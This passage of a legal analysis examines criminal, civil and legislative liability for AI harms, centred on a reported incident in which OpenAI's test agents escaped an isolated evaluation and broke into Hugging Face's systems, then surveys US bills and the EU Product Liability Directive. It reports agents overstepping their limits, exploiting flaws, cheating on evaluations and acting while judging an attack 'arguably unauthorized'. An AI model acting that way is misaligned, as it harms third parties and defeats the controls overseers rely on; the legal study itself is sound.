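A prosecution would probably fail on the mental element. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argue in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that testing a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks could count as reckless under section 1030(a)(5)(B). That may be right, but recklessness in that provision applies only to the damage. The prosecutor must first prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorization. Congress changed the requirement from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986 to avoid punishing people who access someone else's files by mistake.

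Cohen and colleagues rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program in 1988 that was meant to spread unnoticed. A design mistake made it copy itself much too fast and crash computers at universities and military sites across the country. The appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorized access, even if he had not intended the damage. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to attack practice targets inside a closed environment. *Morris* would therefore help prosecutors convict a developer that deliberately sent an agent into someone else's network and did more harm than it expected, but it does not cover a developer that never meant the agent to leave that environment.

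They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a judge let car owners sue over a software update that damaged their vehicles. That case has the same limitation, since Porsche sent the update on purpose.

### Whose intent counts?

If 700 OpenAI employees had broken into Hugging Face to finish an assignment, prosecutors could probably have convicted the company under respondeat superior, even if it had forbidden hacking. The AI agents' written reasoning would look like evidence of guilty knowledge if a person had written it. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But an AI agent is not an employee or a legal person, and no court has attributed a model's state of mind to its developer.

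Prosecutors would have to show that a human had the intent. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three situations. If someone tells an agent to hack a company, the agent is a tool and the person is guilty. If someone gives a vague instruction to an agent known to be good at hacking, the result depends on how foreseeable the intrusion was. If the agent does something nobody anticipated, intent is very hard to prove unless the company responsible for the agent had ignored warnings or disabled controls.

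OpenAI had received warnings and had disabled some controls, so it is in a worse position than a company taken completely by surprise. Prosecutors might argue wilful blindness. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a person who believes a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it can count as knowing it. But the staff who responded to the June alert investigated it and misjudged its importance, which is not deliberate avoidance. Wilful blindness also normally substitutes for knowledge, but the CFAA requires intentional access.

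A court could also combine what different employees knew. One team saw forbidden internet access in May, and the responders in June and July knew other facts. OpenAI maintains that the leaders responsible for the July response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed jurors to add up employees' knowledge. Later courts have been much less willing to combine innocent states of mind into an intent that no single employee had.

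Knowing that models behave like this could make a company reckless if the people who approved the tests understood the risk and went ahead without good reason. The strongest evidence of recklessness is OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July, two days after it discovered the takeover of an internal system. In its defence, OpenAI had by then closed the security holes it knew about, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. These steps weigh against recklessness, because people who try to fix a danger and fail are usually only careless.

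President Trump told the Attorney General in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 to prioritize computer crimes committed with AI. The order does not change what prosecutors must prove, and the CFAA would remain a poor fit for a catastrophe that nobody intended. The CFAA's heaviest penalty, life in prison for causing a death, applies only to people who intended to damage a computer.

### British law

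Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. Section 1 covers someone who makes a computer perform a function intending to gain access they know is unauthorized. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) doubts that this section would cover OpenAI's conduct, and suggests that the Act may not cover developers who are negligent or reckless in containing an AI system.

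Section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015, looks more suitable. Under it, a person can get life in prison for an unauthorized act that causes or risks serious damage to human welfare or national security, even if they were only reckless about that damage. But they must still know that the act is unauthorized. A developer that believed its agents were attacking only practice targets would not have known that, however dangerous the test was.

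### The negligence case

Negligence requires no guilty intent, so Hugging Face would have a much stronger civil claim than prosecutors would have a criminal case. The facts closely resemble the example van der Merwe and colleagues gave in 2024, in which a computer worm escapes from a company's test.

Hugging Face would first have to show that the harm was foreseeable. A few months earlier, METR had reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks" (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Cheating on a test is very different from attacking another company, and Arnold and Llerena find it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected such an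 attack. But OpenAI also had its own warnings from May, June and early July, and by 7 July it knew that agents in this test would break into computers they were not supposed to touch.

To show breach, Hugging Face could point to several precautions that OpenAI did not take. OpenAI could have kept the tests closed until it understood why the agents had misbehaved. It could have run the monitoring it uses on its public products, which by its own account would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It could have given agents a way to abandon impossible tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

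Courts generally bar plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, so the stricter isolation that OpenAI introduced later would be of limited use to plaintiffs. OpenAI's published timeline would be far more useful because it discloses internal information, such as the advice of 27 June, that plaintiffs usually have to fight to obtain.

Causation would be relatively simple, because the intrusion would not have happened that week if the tests had stayed closed. Loss is more complicated. Hugging Face paid to investigate the attack, rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it could argue that the agents had damaged its property. Other businesses that only lost income would probably recover nothing. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover purely financial losses after a huge gas leak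 drove away their customers.

The CFAA's civil claim, in section 1030(g), allows broader recovery of losses. A victim with at least $5,000 of loss can recover the cost of responding to the intrusion and restoring its systems. The victim must still prove a violation of the Act, including intentional access, but only to the civil standard. The section also excludes claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, and OpenAI would surely cite that exclusion.

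Under a recent California law, Assembly Bill 316, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability on the ground that the system acted autonomously, so OpenAI cannot defend itself by blaming the agents. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that a company can still raise other defences, such as arguing that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the blame.

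The developer's best defence is that it took reasonable care. It had put the agents in an isolated environment, and they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Turning off safeguards was necessary to find out what the models could do, and society benefits from that knowledge. Hugging Face's own security flaws could also reduce any award. Other developers were no more careful. Anthropic's models could reach the internet without exploiting a flaw because someone had left the connection open.

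This defence is fairly good for the period before 27 June and poor after 5 July. OpenAI could reasonably plead an unknown flaw the first time, but by July it had seen its agents find one and could expect them to look for others. Following industry practice would not excuse OpenAI either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying radios, although most other owners did not either, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

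A claim against Anthropic would be easier in one respect, because checking whether a test computer is connected to the internet takes little effort or money. But Anthropic had less warning than OpenAI, and it would dispute how much of the fault lay with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests.

Even if Hugging Face clearly won, OpenAI would pay little. A jury deciding whether OpenAI had been careless could consider all the foreseeable harms, including an attack on a hospital, but compensation would cover only what Hugging Face lost. Punitive damages would be difficult to get because California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a corporation pays them only if an officer, director or managing agent was responsible. OpenAI's statement that its leaders did not understand the warnings would help it avoid punitive damages.

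### Who has sued

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue. LASST, a public interest law group, filed the first known suit on 29 September. The suit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, and seeks a court order against further hacking. OpenAI called the case meritless, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. LASST may have trouble showing a personal stake in the dispute because the agents did not attack it.

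OpenAI faces a more formidable opponent in the State of California, which sued it in November. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Its objection is understandable, because Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, but it is rarely a defence that others did the same.

By early December 2026, no prosecutor had announced charges and no party had announced a settlement. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called both the test and OpenAI's response to it "reckless" (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

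### Proposals for new crimes

On 30 September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Representative Ro Khanna had already published a plan that includes criminal penalties and liability for companies, certification of new models, and a new federal agency, as Gold (2026) describes in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.

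The most direct way to fill the gap would be to make it an offence to run a dangerous system, even in a private test, while consciously ignoring a serious risk that it will escape control. Mishcon de Reya raises the possibility of an offence of reckless release for Britain, but an offence limited to release would not cover this intrusion, because OpenAI never released the model that led the attack.

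Such a law would add least in cases where people die, because a person who recklessly causes a death, including through a computer, can already be guilty of manslaughter. Many American states also punish people who recklessly put others in danger of death, even if nobody is hurt. The new offence would matter more for attacks that cause enormous financial damage, and for near misses like this one, where compensation is too small to deter a large company.

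Fair notice is the main legal objection. The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish the July tests under a later law, and courts strike down criminal laws too vague for people to know what is forbidden. Requiring recklessness helps because it limits the crime to people who were aware of the danger. But developers have no agreed standard for how well they must contain an agent, so they could not be sure which risks a jury would later call unjustifiable. Each incident gives them more notice. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* calls the risk "no longer hypothetical" after two disclosures in nine days.

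Liability for recklessness also has a drawback as a deterrent, because it depends on what a person knew. The on-call employee who saw the June alert would be more exposed than an executive who never heard about it. Congress could avoid this by applying the responsible corporate officer doctrine to specific duties, such as stopping a test when an agent breaks out and telling a named senior officer before resuming. These duties would give developers clearer notice than a general ban on recklessness.

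The most serious practical objection is that prosecutions would discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Arnold and Llerena concluded that state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, since most of their reporting triggers depend on injury or very large losses. They add that companies attract more scrutiny when they volunteer information. Anthropic's victims would probably never have learned who attacked them if Anthropic had not searched its own records. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced its drafting and editing decisions, although it stands by its report's conclusions.

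OpenAI's disclosure was only partly voluntary, because Hugging Face's own investigation had already found traces of OpenAI's systems. But OpenAI published far more than it had to, and its opponents can now use much of it in court. One of the bills that Senator Mark Warner promoted after the attack would require secure testing but keep incident reporting voluntary, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. If Congress also created new crimes, companies that disclosed incidents would face a greater risk of prosecution than those that stayed silent. It would make more sense to require reports, as aviation regulators do for serious accidents, and to bar prosecutors from using a prompt and honest report against the company that filed it. Victims could still sue on the underlying facts, and the heaviest penalties could fall on companies that hid a break-out.

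## American liability bills, from California's SB 1047 to the CLAIM Act

Since 2024, American legislators have proposed some bills to make AI developers pay for catastrophes and others to shield them from liability. The bills that would make developers pay differ mainly in whether a victim must prove that the developer was careless, that the model was defective, or only that the model caused the harm. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but neither law gives victims a new right to compensation.

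### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the California legislature in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep these models from causing a "critical harm" or materially helping someone else cause one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

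SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to write a safety plan and have a way to shut the model down (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). An earlier draft would also have required the developer's chief technology officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, but lawmakers removed the perjury clause.

Only the state attorney general could have sued over a breach of the duty of care. If the breach caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty would have been up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first breach, and up to 30 per cent for a later one. A developer that had spent $100 million on computing would have risked a $10 million penalty for a first breach. The attorney general could also have asked for damages and a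 court order.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He also objected that it held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. The concern about smaller models is reasonable, but it is a reason to cover more models. The objection about settings suits lending or hiring better than catastrophes, because an attacker can choose to use a model sold for office work to help attack a water system.

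### What California and New York enacted

Newsom convened a working group after the veto, and the legislature based SB 53 on its advice. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it in September 2025. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

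SB 53 has no duty of care, no shutdown requirement and no outside audits. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 18 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

New York's RAISE Act became weaker in much the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it to resemble SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. From 1 January 2027, developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours.

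Neither law lets a victim sue over a breach, but both could help a victim in an ordinary negligence case. If a company broke its published safety plan, the jury could use the plan as a standard for judging the company's conduct.

### The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme technological risks, published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, which few courts seem likely to do on their own. A victim would have to prove that a model caused a catastrophic harm, but not that the developer was careless or the model defective. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that negligence is impossible to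 prove when the evidence is kept inside a few companies' labs.

Any one of four outcomes would count as catastrophic:

- the death of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Deaths and injuries can add up over twelve months and across all of one developer's models. If a company's chatbots caused 100 suicides in a year, the families could therefore rely on strict liability, but each family would still have to prove causation.

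Liability would be joint and several, so victims could collect the full amount from any frontier developer that helped build the model, and that developer could then recover the others' shares. Customers, cloud providers and users would owe nothing under the bill, though ordinary tort law would still apply to them. A developer that released a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, even if someone else had modified the model.

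Some of the bill's drafting could backfire. To stop developers from pushing their liability onto small customers, the bill voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer. An insurance policy is also a promise to indemnify, and the bill makes no exception for insurers. Read literally, the clause would void the cover that a strictly liable company most needs. The definition of "developer" also includes anyone who controls the company through day-to-day authority over training or release, so a chief executive might personally owe the full damages.

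The bill does nothing about the judgment-proof problem, because it requires no insurance, security or shared fund.

### Does 10²⁶ operations still pick out the right models?

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 1047 would not have covered them. Newsom was right that a compute threshold could miss dangerous models, but he expected the missed models to be small and specialised, and these are general-purpose models from a leading company.

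The institute's bill mostly avoids the problem because it applies the 10²⁶-operation threshold to the company. A developer qualifies if it has carried out at least one training run above 10²⁶ operations and controls a model capable of catastrophic harm, even if that model took less computing to train. In the institute's two-page summary, however, the model itself must exceed 10²⁶ operations. A legislator who worked from the summary would exempt most of the 2026 Claude models.

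Even the full text would miss a new company that caught up with the leaders without doing a training run that large. The bill puts the number in brackets, so each state could lower it, but that would also cover more companies whose models pose little danger. A threshold based on tested capabilities would last longer, but it would give developers a reason to test less unless the law required the tests.

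### Defective products and rogue agents

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Hawley compared them to a defective toy car in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). A victim could win by proving that careless design or an inadequate warning caused the harm, or that the developer broke an express promise about the product.

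The developer would also be liable, even if it had taken "all possible care", if the victim proved that the product was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. This rule may be less strict in practice than the institute's bill, because the Act does not define a defective condition and courts might borrow the Act's test for careless design. Under that test, the victim must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which would be impossible if nobody knew how to build a safer model.

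Several provisions would make it easier for victims to win compensation. A jury could infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. A model's design includes its "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could be liable for harm from an ability it did not plan. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the victim could claim from the business that ran the model instead. The institute's bill contains nothing similar.

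But a design defect must have existed when the developer sold or distributed the model, so the Act would probably not cover attacks by unreleased models, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The Act would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks could raise due-process problems. Bexis (2025), a critic of the bill, objects that its findings rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable.

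Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, released as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, is closer to the institute's approach. It would let third parties sue developers more easily, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). A victim of a rogue agent would not need to show what a better developer would have done.

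A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would keep a test of reasonableness, making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

The Trump administration also says it prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety. But he and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law is enough. Weil (2026) disagrees in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

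### Bills that would shield developers

ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls immunity a "carrot" that governments can offer in exchange for audits and disclosure. Two bills follow this approach.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, makes an error using its product. PYMNTS reported that, to qualify, the developer would have to publish key design specifications and a model card describing the model's abilities and limits. A developer that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct would lose the protection, according to NBC News. The idea is that a trained professional can check the model's work. That is sensible for a routine contract or prescription, but less so when an error could cause a catastrophe. If an engineer relied on a model's faulty calculation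 and a dam failed, the people downstream would be left with claims against an engineering firm that could pay far less than the developer.

Illinois's SB 3444, which state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, specifically addresses liability for catastrophes. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill. Under the bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. The harm must result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model's conduct that occurs without meaningful human intervention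 and would be a crime if a human did it.

In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it, and publish a report on each model's tests. The bill lists topics for the protocol to cover but sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer could be immune from negligence claims even if its protocol promised very little.

The threshold also gives developers more protection when they do more harm. Families could sue a careless developer whose model killed 99 people and did less than $1 billion of damage, but not one whose model killed 100. Price-Anderson protects companies from the largest losses too, but only after insurance and the reactor owners have paid about $16 billion, whereas SB 3444 has no compensation fund.

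In July 2026 Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315. It requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). OpenAI endorsed that bill too, as did Anthropic, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026).

### How Congress could erase state claims

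Most claims against AI developers rest on state law. If Congress preempted that law without creating a federal claim, victims could have no legal basis to sue. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but some did so anyway. A president's order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding state AI laws generally would require an act of Congress.

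In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call (2026). It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The penalties are fines and court orders, which do not compensate victims.

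Small differences in wording determine whether a law like this also bars suits for damages. In *Riegel*, the medical device case, a ban on state "requirements" barred them. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court let a man sue the maker of a boat engine whose propeller had killed his wife. It held that a ban on state "law or regulation" about boat safety did not cover ordinary tort claims. The June draft would probably not bar negligence claims, since negligence law does not target AI. It would almost certainly suspend a state law based on the institute's bill, which singles out AI development as abnormally dangerous.

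Federal law can block a tort claim even when the statute expressly preserves such claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The Supreme Court barred her claim despite a clause preserving common-law liability, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. If a federal agency let AI developers choose their own safeguards, a developer could argue that claims challenging its choice are barred too.

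Congress could override state rules without taking away victims' claims. The AI LEAD Act would displace only state laws that conflict with it and let states keep stronger protections. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would suspend state AI regulation for three years but keep the common law, including negligence. Trahan's two drafts could also work together, with the CLAIM Act giving victims a federal claim while the June draft suspends state statutes.

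### Who would pay for an attack on a power grid?

Suppose someone subscribes to an American developer's frontier model, gets around its safeguards and uses it to break into a utility's control systems. One state loses power for three days. Forty people die, $300 million of equipment burns out, and businesses with no physical damage lose $4 billion of income. The police never find the attacker.

Under ordinary negligence law, the families and the utility would have to prove that the developer's safeguards were careless and that better ones would have stopped the attack. If they won, and the families received as much on average as those in the Boeing verdicts, the developer would owe about $1.7 billion, or 30 per cent of the total loss. The businesses would probably get nothing, because their losses were purely financial.

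The families' claims might fail before that point, because courts have worried about unlimited liability for blackouts. During the New York City blackout of 1977, a 77-year-old tenant fell on his building's dark stairs. New York's highest court held in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) that the power company owed him no duty, because his landlord was the customer for the electricity on the stairs. A developer would argue that it was even less connected to the people who lost power.

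| Text | What it would change | Main obstacle for victims |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The attorney general could seek penalties and damages | Proof that the developer lacked reasonable care |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The state could collect a fine | Victims receive none of the fine |
| Institute's model bill | Families and the utility could recover without proving fault | Proof that the model caused the blackout |
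| AI LEAD Act | Individuals could sue over foreseeable misuse of a defective model | Proof of a defect |
| CLAIM Act draft | Victims could sue a developer that had taken reasonable care | Whether an attack that a person directed is covered |
| RISE Act | Nothing, because the attacker is not a licensed professional | The same as in negligence law |
| SB 3444 | Nothing, because a person directed the attack | The same as in negligence law |

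Forty deaths and $300 million of damage fall short of the institute's thresholds for deaths and property, but disrupting critical infrastructure is enough by itself. The bill does not specify whether businesses could recover purely financial losses, and most of the potential compensation depends on whether they could.

The AI LEAD Act counts financial injury as harm, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. A shopkeeper could claim for lost income, but an incorporated factory or the utility itself apparently could not. This may be an oversight, because the Act's headings refer to harm to businesses.

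Which liability shield applies depends on the facts. If an AI agent had attacked the grid with no meaningful human intervention and killed 100 people, SB 3444 would take away the families' negligence claims. If the utility's licensed engineer had caused the blackout by following a model's bad advice, the RISE Act would protect the developer.

The Institute for Law & AI argued in a statement to senators that existing law does too little to deter malicious misuse of AI. The White House's proposed framework would deter it even less, because it would not hold developers responsible for misuse by third parties, according to The Fulcrum. The framework is hard to reconcile with Bessent's view that liability guarantees safety, since developers themselves warn about catastrophes like the grid attack.

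### Objections from developers and open-weight advocates

Opponents say that liability will slow innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy, and Lummis's office says current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk". A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI responds, as Weil does, that worthwhile projects should stay profitable under liability. The objection is stronger against the AI LEAD Act, which covers every kind of harm and nearly any software that makes predictions or recommendations, than against the institute's bill, which applies only to catastrophes and a handful of companies.

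Developers also object to paying for crimes they tried to prevent. Under strict liability, a developer with excellent safeguards would pay as much for a successful attack as one with none. Supporters of strict liability can answer that good safeguards make such payments rarer. Even so, requiring proof of a defect seems fair in misuse cases, because a criminal shares the blame and a jury can compare one developer's safeguards with another's. The requirement is less fair when an AI agent acts on its own, because the developer may be the only one who could have prevented the harm.

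Open-weight developers face a further difficulty because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would harm open-source development. The institute's bill would expose these developers to liability for what strangers do with their models over five years. Suppose a large developer releases a model with safeguards, and a start-up strips them out and sells the result to an attacker. Under the bill, the large developer would owe all the damages, and the start-up would owe nothing unless it had also done a training run above 10²⁶ operations. Victims could still sue the start-up for negligence, but it would probably have little money.

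The usual reply is that a developer who cannot recall a model should be more careful before releasing it. The five-year limit and the foreseeability test also reduce the risk. But some American companies would probably stop releasing weights, and their users might switch to models from foreign developers, who are much harder to sue.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) raises the question of who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model in the cloud and the agent harms another company. Under the institute's bill, only the model's original developer would pay. Under the AI LEAD Act, the business that ran the agent could have to pay if the developer was abroad or bankrupt. This would make victims more likely to collect something and give businesses a reason to choose models from solvent developers, but a small company could owe damages for a flaw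 it had no practical way to find.

Ball argues that different rules in every state would hurt start-ups and open-source projects most, because they can least afford lawyers. That is a good argument for one national standard, but it does not justify leaving victims without a claim. Developers already operate under fifty versions of negligence law.

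## The European Union: the Product Liability Directive and the Commission's powers over AI models

American courts and legislators still disagree about whether an AI model is a product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software, including AI models, as a product, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. The AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, powers to keep a dangerous general-purpose model off the European market.

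### Who can claim, and for what

The Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Only human beings can claim, not companies or public bodies. An insurer that has compensated a victim can take over the victim's claim, and national law may let a representative sue for many victims at once. The Directive covers:

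- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work
- lost or corrupted data, unless the owner used it for work.

Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. A purely financial loss does not count by itself.

Member states may not cap a company's liability under the Directive. The 1985 directive it replaces let them limit a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products, and Germany set its limit at €85 million. Removing the caps matters most in a catastrophe. But the Directive does not require companies to carry insurance, so it leaves the judgment-proof problem in place. Member states may choose to compensate the victims of an insolvent company through a special scheme, preferably one that doesn't use public money.

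Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to compensation ends 10 years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

The new rules apply to products put on the market after 8 December 2026. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought that date forward by one day. Models already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. However, a substantially modified model counts as a new product, and an update can be a substantial modification.

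A directive normally binds companies only after each country has written it into national law. By August 2026, Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so and twelve other countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. If a country misses the 9 December deadline, victims there may have to rely on the old rules for a time.

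### Evidence, presumptions and the unknown defect

A victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once the victim shows that the claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The disclosure duty is a larger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, where plaintiffs already have broad rights to a defendant's documents.

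Courts also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. They presume causation if the damage is typical of the defect.

For AI, the most useful presumption covers cases that are too technical for the victim to prove even after disclosure. The victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Under the Directive's recitals (its explanatory notes), the victim need not explain how the AI system works to qualify. The presumption helps most in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of certainty. It may add little in Ireland, where the civil standard is already "more likely than not". The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

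A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available anywhere. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. For a model on the developer's own servers, discoveries made after release probably count too, because the model stays under its control. If researchers published a way around the safeguards in March and a criminal used it in June, this defence would probably fail.

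The defence removes much of the advantage of strict liability for new dangers. TEPCO had to pay for an accident that the courts treated as unforeseeable, but an AI developer in the same position might owe nothing. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft law leaves it out. The Directive also lets a country remove the defence for a specific category of products if doing so is in the public interest, so a government could remove it for frontier models alone.

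### A criminal uses a model to attack a chemical plant

Suppose a criminal subscribes to an American developer's model in 2028 and gets around its safeguards. Acting as an agent, the model breaks into the control system of a German chemical plant and releases chlorine over a nearby town. Sixty people die and 2,000 need hospital treatment.

The model is a product, and the developer sold access to it in Europe. If a German judgment were hard to enforce in America, the victims could probably claim against the developer's authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires foreign developers to appoint one, as The Next Web notes, but a representative may own very little.

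A criminal's role in the harm does not reduce the developer's liability if a defect also contributed. The directive's recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security flaw in a product. An American court might instead treat the crime as an intervening cause.

Proving the defect would be harder. Nobody can expect a general-purpose model to be impossible to misuse, so the victims would have to argue that people are entitled to expect safeguards that withstand known ways of getting around them. The presumption that a product is defective if it obviously malfunctions probably would not help them, because the recitals connect foreseeable use with lawful behaviour.

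The presumption about safety rules is more promising. Under the AI Act, companies that make the most capable models must look for and limit the dangers those models create. A court might presume a defect if the claimant proved that this developer had failed to do so. The developer would reply that these are rules about managing risk, not product safety requirements, and no court has decided the point.

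The claim would be weaker if the model had only told the criminal how to attack the plant, because information is not a product under the Directive. The judge in *Garcia* similarly distinguished an app's design from the ideas in it. The claim would fail if the criminal had stolen the model before its release, because a developer is not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service.

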